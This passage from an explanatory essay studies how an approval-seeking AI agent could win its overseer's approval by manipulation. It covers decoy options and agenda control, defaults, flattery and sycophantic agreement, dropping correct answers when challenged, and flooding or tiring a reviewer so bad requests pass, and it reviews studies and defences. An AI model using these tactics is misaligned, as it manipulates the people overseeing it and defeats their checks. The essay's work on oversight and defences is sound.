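largest acceptable budget = 2 × ideal − fallback.

The official could get 100 if the fallback were 0 but only 60 if it were 40, because he can ask for more when refusing would leave the voter worse off. Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if the official can impose some tax without asking them, because that makes the fallback less bad.

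The official wants a large budget and needs only the manager's consent. An approval-seeking agent wants a high rating, so it would use the power to choose the proposal differently. If the manager rates proposals from 0 to 10, she will give a budget of 80 a poor mark even if she accepts it, so the agent should propose 50. The two budgets are equally good for the agent only if the rating is yes or no, in which case something else, such as the work each involves, could decide between them. When the rating is graded, the agent has more to gain from choosing which alternatives to present alongside its proposal.

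### Contrast, decoys and defaults

Suppose the manager judges each action partly by comparison, following an invented rule:

rating = 5 + value of the action − average value of the alternatives shown.

An action worth 6 gets an approval rating of 4.5 when presented beside options worth 8 and 5, but 8.5 beside options worth 3 and 2. Its informed rating is 6 in both cases, so changing the other options moves the approval gap from −1.5 to +2.5.

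This rule doesn't make the agent prefer bad actions. If it proposed the option worth 8 beside the ones worth 3 and 2, the sum would be 10.5, which is more than the scale allows. But making the alternatives a point worse on average raises the score as much as making the action a point better, and an agent can list poor alternatives in seconds. The scale also stops at 10, so if the alternatives are worth 1 on average, every action worth 6 or more gets the full score, and the agent has no reason to look for the option worth 8.

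Raters in ordinary RLHF also compare outputs, but the model doesn't choose which output its answer is compared with. It can use contrast when a single answer lists several options, as the clinic agent's messages often do.

A decoy is a poor alternative that mainly helps the option it resembles, whereas a bad option under the invented rule would help everything else on the list. Suppose the drive costs $400 and keeps 30 days of copies, while the off-site service costs $900 and would survive a fire. The manager finds these hard to compare. The agent then adds another drive that costs $500 and keeps only 20 days of copies. She won't choose it, but it is plainly worse than the $400 drive and not plainly worse than the off-site service, which costs more. This gives her an easy reason to pick the $400 drive.

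The agent can also decide what happens if the manager does nothing. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of organ donation in European countries. The rate of registered donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registers people by default than where they have to sign up. Part of that difference arises simply because the default registers people who do nothing. An agent can get approval in the same way. If it writes "I'll install the drive on Friday unless you object" and the clinic's software records silence as approval, the manager's approval is recorded even if she never opened the message.

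A menu also makes the result partly her own decision. People tend to defend what they have chosen, and most people in Wu's experiment did not object even to a choice they had not made. The agent might therefore get a better rating for the drive by letting her pick it from a menu of poor options than by recommending it.

### When a committee votes

If several overseers share the decision, the agent could also control the order in which they vote on the options. The economists Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a flying club that was choosing a fleet of aircraft. Discussion had narrowed the possibilities to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly and would decide by majority vote in one meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they conclude that, within a range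 of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose three partners own the clinic and rank the plans differently.

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Drive | Off-site copy | Full duplicate |
| Ben | Off-site copy | Full duplicate | Drive |
| Cleo | Full duplicate | Drive | Off-site copy |

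Two of the three partners prefer the drive to the off-site copy, two prefer the off-site copy to the duplicate, and two prefer the duplicate to the drive. If the agent first has them vote between the off-site copy and the duplicate, the off-site copy wins and then loses to the drive. The agent can make either of the other plans win by starting with a different pair. It would lose this power if one plan could beat each of the others in a direct vote and the partners voted for what they preferred.

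The effect may also weaken if the partners talk. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), describes it as clearly established only in experiments that severely restricted conversation between committee members. In a later experiment, reported in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, members did form coalitions to trade votes, but chairs still arranged the order of proposals in their own favour, and the others punished them only weakly.

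Foresight does not necessarily protect a committee either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models sophisticated voters facing an agenda setter who makes one proposal after another. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, the setter always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the initial default. An approval-seeking agent could use such power if the committee's vote served as its rating, because it would gain whenever its proposal passed.

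### How much a nudge moves people

Researchers often study descriptions, menus and defaults together as nudges, which change the setting of a choice but leave people free to choose. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about two thirds of the comparison group.

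Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that corrects for this bias. They also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study.

| Kind of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results only |
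|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Describing the options | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Arranging the options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Helping people follow through | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For nudges that describe the options, the data were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. For nudges that arrange the options, the evidence was evenly balanced between an effect and no effect, but the most precise results alone favoured an effect by about 3 to 1. Arranging options may therefore influence choices more than describing them does. But the "describing" category also includes nutrition labels and letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours', so its near-zero average doesn't refute the result of the disease experiment.

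Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They name defaults as one of the few exceptions where we can reasonably expect a large and consistent effect. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 earlier meta-analyses, which also covered incentives and other methods. Correction reduced their average effect from 0.173 to 0.063.

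Trials outside universities support the same conclusion. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarises a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, in which nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals but by 1.4 points in trials run by two nudge units, teams that apply such methods in public policy. The smaller effect was still statistically significant.

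Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide many real effects. The models that correct for publication bias assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, these models imply that many studies with negative results went unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Among effects in the intended direction, the corrected models imply averages of 0.26 and 0.44. Data Colada, another blog about research methods, argues that a single average for such different studies is meaningless.

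The average effect matters less for an approval-seeking agent than for a government planning a campaign, because the agent can keep whatever works. Suppose effects average only 0.04 but have a standard deviation of 0.3, the spread that Replication Index gets from the model Maier and colleagues used. If an agent tried ten nudges at random and kept the strongest, its expected effect would be about 0.5. This assumes that effects follow a bell curve and that the agent has enough ratings to tell a strong nudge from a lucky one. It also assumes that effects vary between studies because the nudges differ, and that the agent could use those nudges on one manager, but much of the variation may come from the setting or the people. Even so, a small average gives her little protection from an agent that has had thousands of ratings to learn from.

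### When an AI presents the options

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far an AI can steer a choice from a large catalogue. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from almost 5,500, using either a search page or a chat with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

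| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero.

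Position alone made little difference. The models steered people mostly through what they wrote about the books, including the ones they were not promoting. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another one, and they often attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The caveats and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, ahead of tailoring the pitch to the person. Praise for the sponsored book was so common that its effect would have been hard to detect. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, these associations may not be causal. Still, they fit the idea that an agent can make its preferred option look better by comparison if it frames the alternatives unfavorably, without removing any of them.

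Labels and a warning did not reduce the effect by a statistically reliable amount. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored without recognising the model's arguments as persuasion. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the DISARM interface marked the manipulative phrases themselves and removed most of a hidden aim's influence. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, which reviews research on nudges in general, reports that disclosure does not affect people's susceptibility, but that whether they already wanted the option does.

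People could swap their book for a dollar afterwards. In each version, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between people the model had tried to persuade and the rest. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion versions. People who kept their book may have been defending their choice or may have liked the book, and the experiment can't show which. People also reported higher satisfaction with every chat version than with the search page, so a rating at the end would not have exposed the steering.

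The researchers told these models to promote the books, and choosing a cheap novel is a low-stakes decision. The experiment therefore shows what such models can do when instructed, but not whether training on approval would teach them to do it.

AI can also improve a decision by helping with the shortlist. In *Better Together* (2025), an AI asked job candidates a standard set of questions and wrote a report for the recruiter, who then drew up the shortlist. The final interviewers did not know which method had selected each candidate. They passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with these reports and 29% of those shortlisted from CVs and an automated score. The difference of 17.5 points is an imprecise estimate, with a standard error of 8.5. But the AI had no favoured candidate to promote, and the final interview measured quality separately from the recruiter's impression.

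An AI can produce a skewed list of options even when it has no option to promote. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a working recruitment platform and found that human recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone. More deliberation by the recruiters was associated with fairer lists. The study analysed platform data and did not run a randomised experiment, so other differences between the lists may have contributed to these results.

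### Taking control of the menu away from the agent

Randomising the order of the options is easy but probably a weak defence. In the book experiment, listing sponsored books first in the chat raised their share about 7 points above chance, while active persuasion raised it by 41. For the three partners, a random voting order would stop the agent from picking the winner, but the result would then depend on chance.

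A required "none of these" option helps only if the manager can safely choose it. If the clinic has no backup today, refusing every plan leaves the records unprotected tonight, and she will probably accept the drive. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal studied a change to the fallback for rejected school budgets in Oregon. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending, which sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets through the threat of a bad fallback. The clinic could similarly keep its old backup service running for another month while the agent looks for better plans.

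An unattractive "none" option can even help the agent under the invented contrast rule. Suppose an action worth 6 appears beside options worth 8 and 5. If the manager counts "none" as another alternative worth 1, the action's rating rises from 4.5 to about 6.3. She should treat "none" as a way to reject all the plans rather than as another plan to compare.

Having an outside technician add options helps more, because the agent loses the monopoly that Romer and Rosenthal's official depends on. If the technician adds the plan worth 8 to the menu of plans worth 3 and 2, the rating of the agent's action falls from 8.5 to about 6.7, and the manager can choose the better plan. The technician should describe that plan herself, since the agent could otherwise add excessive caveats to it, as the bookselling models did. Asking a second copy of the same AI is less reliable, because the same training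 may have taught it to leave out the same plans.

The manager could also rate each plan separately against a standard she wrote down before seeing any of them. Her criteria might include whether a copy is kept outside the building, whether the clinic could restore everything within a day, and whether anyone has tested the restore recently. A plan that deserves a 6 then gets about a 6 whatever other plans the agent presents with it, so contrast and decoys mostly stop working.

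A fixed standard doesn't remove framing, because the overseer still has to read a description of each plan. A standard form can help by stating both how many records a plan would save and how many it would lose. It should also list the other changes she has recently approved, so that she can see their combined effect. When 86 people could see the combined effect of each pair of gambles, they all avoided the worse pair.

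She also can't learn from the standard that a better plan exists. If a plan worth 6 meets the standard and nobody has mentioned the plan worth 8, she will approve the plan worth 6. So she still needs someone other than the agent to look for alternatives.

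## Flattery, agreement and emotional appeals

A standard form can stop the agent from describing a backup plan too favorably, but it doesn't control how the clinic's manager feels about the agent. The agent can praise her, agree with her opinions, or appeal to feelings such as guilt, pity or attachment. Each can raise the score she gives a plan, even if she knows exactly what the plan does.

A compliment can raise the agent's score by making the overseer like it more, since people tend to mark those they like generously, or simply by putting her in a better mood. If the agent seems to have put extra effort into fixing her calendar, she may want to return the favour. And if it writes "I've worked on this all week and I'd hate to let you down", she may feel unkind giving it a 3.

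Flattery, agreement and emotional appeals don't all change which plan the overseer rates highest. Suppose that after reading a plain report she would rate the off-site copy 7 and the drive in the cupboard 5, though she had said beforehand that she liked the idea of a drive.

| What the agent adds | Off-site copy | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 5 |
| Praise for the manager, whichever plan it proposes | 8 | 6 |
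| "You were right" when it proposes the drive | 7 | 8 |

The praise raises her rating of both plans by a point, so an agent that always flatters her still gets the highest rating by proposing the off-site copy. The praise does harm if she approves anything rated 6 or more, because the drive now passes. Agreement raises her rating of only the plan she already favoured, so the agent now gets the highest rating by proposing that plan, even though it is the worse one. An emotional appeal could have either effect, depending on whether the agent makes it for every plan or only for some.

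Even praise that leaves the ranking alone will spread in ordinary RLHF, because the compliment decides between two otherwise equal replies.

### Evidence from offices and early computers

Psychologists call attempts to become more likeable ingratiation. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly stronger one on liking. The effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging was its target or a bystander.

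Wayne and Liden (1995), in *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, found that workers' efforts to make a good impression in real workplaces influenced their performance ratings indirectly, through how much supervisors liked them and saw them as similar to themselves. They measured the efforts, liking and perceived similarity six weeks after workers and supervisors had been paired, and collected the ratings at six months. Workers were not randomly assigned to ingratiate themselves, so some other trait of theirs may explain part of the link.

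Flattery from a computer can have some of the same effects. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or neutral feedback. The insincere-praise group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their work, but they still felt better than the neutral group, thought they had done better, and rated the interaction and the computer more highly. Sincere praise had similar effects, although groups of about fourteen people are too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of praise. Lee (2008) tested the same idea with a trivia game in which people knew the computer might give wrong answers, and reported consistent results.

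People also reciprocate help from machines. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer, and that they worked longer and better for it. The experiment measured effort, not ratings. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) is closer to the manager's situation. It reports that people rate a computer more highly when that same computer asks for the rating. They appear reluctant to criticise it directly. An agent that ends its report with "How did I do?" could raise its rating in the same way.

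*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.26 between feeling guilty and complying with a request. If half of a group felt guilty and half of the whole group complied, that correlation would mean that 63% of the guilty half complied, compared with 37% of the others. Complying with a request is different from giving a high mark, but the two are nearly equivalent when an overseer's rating is a yes or a no.

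### When an AI takes the user's side

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) describes work from 2023 by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, among others, indicating that models learn in RLHF that agreeing with a user's stated preferences earns reward. Most early tests of sycophancy covered factual claims, such as whether a model would accept that Nice is the capital of France.

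*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models approve of what users have done, which is harder to check. The 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which somebody had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

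The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The reply or the model either took the person's side or did not. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the study, the researchers told the agreeable chat model to answer like someone who views the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". They did not tell it to flatter the user.

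The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, when the AI took their side.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
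| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeable model's ability and integrity more. Many called it "objective" or "fair", though it had only agreed with them. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an agreeable reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. The study recorded what people wrote and intended immediately afterwards, not what they went on to do.

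Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. Some of the roughly half-point difference in quality ratings may therefore be a penalty for criticism rather than a bonus for agreement. Training would favour the agreeable reply either way.

These ratings fit the case of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, which the users in OpenAI's trial had seemed to like.

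### Agents with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied which tactics an AI uses to push people toward bad decisions. They randomly assigned 233 people to either financial decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

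All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had information about the user's personality. The neutral agent was instructed to benefit the user. The manipulative agent had a secret target, with 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same target and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

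| Outcome | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
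| Emotional: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for two of the financial results, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The gap between the agents is large with either set of figures.

The agent with the list preferred pleasant tactics. In emotional decisions, 45.8% of its replies used "pleasure induction", an appeal to good feelings, and only 5.1% used guilt. In financial decisions, pleasure induction fell to 29.8% and guilt to 2.4%, while diversion rose from 14.4% to 23.1%. The agent also used more justifications, urgency and invented information in financial decisions. When it used tactics that weren't on the list, it mostly reassured people and reinforced what they already thought.

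How often an agent uses a tactic is poor evidence that the tactic works. The agent without the list did about as much harm, so the hidden target seems to have mattered more than any technique. The list may also have made the agent's motives easier to detect. In the financial group, 28.9% of people who met the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the other manipulative agent and none for the neutral one.

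The helpfulness figures are the most relevant to an approval-seeking agent. In financial decisions, people preferred the neutral agent, so training on their opinions would have slightly favoured honesty. In emotional decisions, the neutral agent and the plain manipulative agent did equally well, so training would hardly have favoured either. But the decisions were hypothetical. The agents were also pursuing a target that the researchers had given them, so the experiment doesn't show that a wish for approval would lead an agent to the same tactics.

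### Giving way when a human objects

Agreement is especially harmful when the overseer is trying to check the agent's work. The manager might ask, "Are you sure about the off-site copy? I think the drive is safer." If the agent then drops a correct recommendation, her check has introduced an error.

Jittham tested this with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, were genuine. In one version, the user then contradicted whatever the model had answered and asked it to reconsider. The models reversed between 15.5% and 34% of their judgements, and in 13% to 27.5% of all cases they gave up a correct answer. Merely asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

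Since the user always took the opposite side, the objection was correct whenever the model was wrong. Yet the paper reports that, on average, the models abandoned about a third of their right answers and only about 15% of their wrong ones. These rates may be unreliable, because they imply that accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, while the paper reports a fall of 6.3.

All six models are well behind the current ones, and people do little better than chance on the task. A model that is barely confident has some reason to defer to a person who sounds sure. The test also simulated only the rounds of feedback in an agent's work, with no tools or planning. Still, the problem for review doesn't depend on the exact rates. Suppose the clinic's agent has made 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and the manager questions every one.

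| How the agent responds | Right ones withdrawn | Wrong ones withdrawn | Share of withdrawn ones that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way equally often | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 20% |
| Gives way mainly when wrong | 4 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78% |

In the top row, she learns nothing from a withdrawal, because 20% of the withdrawn recommendations were wrong, the same share as among all the recommendations. If each withdrawal replaces a right plan with a wrong one or the reverse, her questions reduce the number of right plans from 80 to 62. In the bottom row, they raise it to 90. She can't easily tell which agent she has, since both thank her and change their minds. She may well rate the first agent higher, because she seems to catch more mistakes with it, though Jittham did not measure ratings.

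Jittham suggests training models to hold their position when they are confident, and designing challenges that separate factual corrections from preferences. For example, the manager could write "the supplier's last restore failed" to correct a fact, or "I'd rather keep the data here" to state a preference. This would make clear whether she was giving the agent new evidence. She could also ask a second copy of the model without telling it her opinion. The copy may share the first one's errors, but it can't adjust its answer to match an opinion it hasn't been given.

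### Warmth without agreement

Some warmth is good service, and a developer who treated every friendly sentence as manipulation would make the agent worse. A manager who has just lost a day of patient records, for example, may need reassurance as well as instructions, and a reply that gives her both is better. If she would still value the kindness after learning why the agent offered it, her informed rating should include it.

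In the experiment that varied tone, Cheng and colleagues changed warmth separately from content to isolate its effect. Each of 804 people read a reply that either took their side or did not, in a style that was either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Taking their side had the effects in the table above. Style did not reliably change how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how they rated the reply's quality. It affected only their trust in the AI's integrity, which agreement raised less when the tone was warm.

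This is encouraging for a developer who wants a kind but candid assistant, because the harm came from what the reply endorsed. Tone may still win approval, though. People read a single reply to an imagined dispute, and months of friendly conversation could have a different effect. In Meta's trial with real users, Han and colleagues attributed most of the extra hearts to a more cheerful tone.

In the early computer experiment, people responded in much the same way to praise they deserved and praise they didn't. So nobody can tell from the manager's pleasure at a compliment whether she earned it, and somebody has to compare the compliment with what she did.

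### Changing what raters read and who they are

One remedy is to remove compliments and emotional appeals from a reply before anyone rates it. A second model could do this with little compute, and it would work against the agent that opens every report by admiring the manager's foresight. It would work much less well against agreement. In "Good instinct, the drive is the sensible choice," the filter can delete the first two words, but it has to leave the recommendation, which is where the agent agrees with the user. In the tone experiment, taking the user's side raised ratings even when the style was neutral. Deleting kind words also prevents raters from rewarding kindness that a user needed.

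Telling raters that an AI wrote a reply helps less than one might hope. Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies but varied the stated source. People who thought an AI had written the replies trusted them less and rated their quality lower, but replies that agreed with them changed their view of the dispute just as much. Unlike the DISARM interface, a label that only names the author leaves readers to work out how the message is influencing them.

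An easy improvement is to have separate software ask for the rating after the conversation with the agent has ended. If people soften their ratings when the computer they are judging asks for them, this should remove some of their reluctance to be critical. It won't remove the effect of a good mood or a sense of obligation.

A stronger safeguard is to use a rater whom the agent did not address. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, pooled studies of how people try to impress interviewers and supervisors. The tactics influenced interview ratings more when the interviewer gave the rating than when an observer did. An outside technician who reads the agent's message to the manager has received no compliment and owes the agent no favour. But she may share the manager's opinions and so be pleased when the agent agrees with them. She should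 therefore rate the recommendation without seeing the manager's stated preferences.

The technician doesn't know, though, whether the manager understood the message or felt able to ask a question. The clinic could have the technician rate the plan and the manager rate how the agent treated her. If the developer adds the two marks, enough charm can still make up for a bad backup. If the manager's mark only breaks ties between the technician's ratings, the agent has a reason to be pleasant but no reason to recommend the drive.

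## Relying on the overseer's trust and fatigue

A standard form or a complete log protects the clinic's manager only if she reads it. She reads less when she is tired, busy or confident in the agent, and she tends to approve what she hasn't read. The agent can therefore win more approvals by getting her to read less.

The agent can exploit tiredness or trust that the overseer already has, for example by holding a risky request until the end of her day. It can also create them. If it breaks one job into twenty small requests, she may stop reading by the twelfth, and after a month of faultless work she may stop much earlier. Flattery can also win her trust. She can avoid the end-of-day request by reviewing only in the mornings, but that won't help if the agent sends more than she can read. If she approved small requests more often than large ones during training, the agent will have learned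 to split its work without planning to tire her.

Faultless work is an awkward case, because the overseer wants it and it makes sense for her to trust a reliable agent. Suppose she starts with no idea how often the agent makes a bad request. After n good requests in a row, the chance that the next one is bad is 1/(n + 2) by a standard rule. Reading a request takes her 2 minutes, and she spots 80% of the bad ones she reads. If a bad request takes 100 minutes to put right, reading saves her time on average only until she has seen 38 good ones. If it could take 10,000 minutes, she should keep reading until she has seen nearly 4,000. Her trust becomes dangerous when she extends it from requests to rename files to requests to delete them. An agent trained only on each action's own rating may have no reason to build trust deliberately, but it can still use the trust its good work creates.

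### How a flood of requests gets bad ones through

Suppose the agent makes two bad requests a day. The manager approves everything except the bad requests she spots, so on average

bad requests that pass = 2 × (1 − share she reads × 0.8).

This assumes that she is as likely to read a bad request as any other. On a day with 40 requests, she has time to read 36 (90%), and on average 0.56 bad ones pass. If the agent splits the same work into 120 requests, she still reads 36 (now 30%), and on average 1.52 bad ones pass.

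| | 40 requests | 120 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share she reads | 90% | 30% |
| Bad requests that pass | 0.56 | 1.52 |
| False approval rate (share of bad requests she approves) | 28% | 76% |
| Share of all requests she approves | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Share a perfect reviewer would approve | 95.0% | 98.3% |

The manager's approval rate rises even though the agent's work is no better. Most of the rise occurs because the two bad requests are now a smaller share of the total. Even a perfect reviewer would approve a larger share of 120 requests than she does of 40. The approval rate alone therefore can't show how carefully a reviewer is reading.

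### Following a machine that has been right before

People also approve bad suggestions they have looked at. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

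| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the X-ray each time, yet even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the ten correct suggestions were there to establish the system's credibility, much as a run of good work would. Every radiologist saw these correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the errors. According to the review, the AI was also simulated, and the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

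Experience may protect people more on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI's findings, some of which were false alarms. When the AI gave false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. Each group contributed only 30 readings with false alarms, so the difference between groups is uncertain. The clinic's manager, as a non-specialist, resembles the inexperienced readers.

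### Long sessions and rare faults

Attention also declines over a long session, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this with the company's coding agent, which asks its user to approve many of the commands it runs. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

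Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the clearly dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may be because the people who got through 50 requests had clicked quickly from the start. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was arguing for an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, people who miss clearly dangerous commands this often provide little protection.

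People also miss more faults when faults are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it with a simulated baggage check in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

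Older research on vigilance mostly used brief signals that people could miss by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A permission request does too, so the manager can miss a fault that is still on her screen. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when they were common, so training doesn't remove the effect of rarity.

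Haste explains some of these misses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed fewer targets when they could correct an answer they had just given. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and instead attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

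The effect does not make a better agent more dangerous overall. At the miss rates from the baggage experiment, a manager checking 100 requests would miss 3.5 bad ones on average if 50 were bad, and 0.3 if one was. Flooding the manager with good requests does add risk, because the number of bad ones stays the same. Hiding one bad request among 99 good ones, instead of sending it with one good one, raises its chance of passing from 7% to 30%, even if the manager looks at all of them.

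Overseers may also miss a fault because its kind is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A manager who regularly catches requests with the wrong folder name may still miss a single request to switch off encryption.

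### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in 2026 that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of its requests, and by August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. It may be right, but a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. The test with the planted command is much better evidence, because everyone should have rejected that command.

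Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may well read plans more closely, but they also have more to disagree with in a plan, since even a safe one may not be what they wanted.

The 97% figure excludes commands that users never see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

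As users gain experience, they more often let an AI agent act without their approval. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around the 750th session. But interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble and stepping in when they see it.

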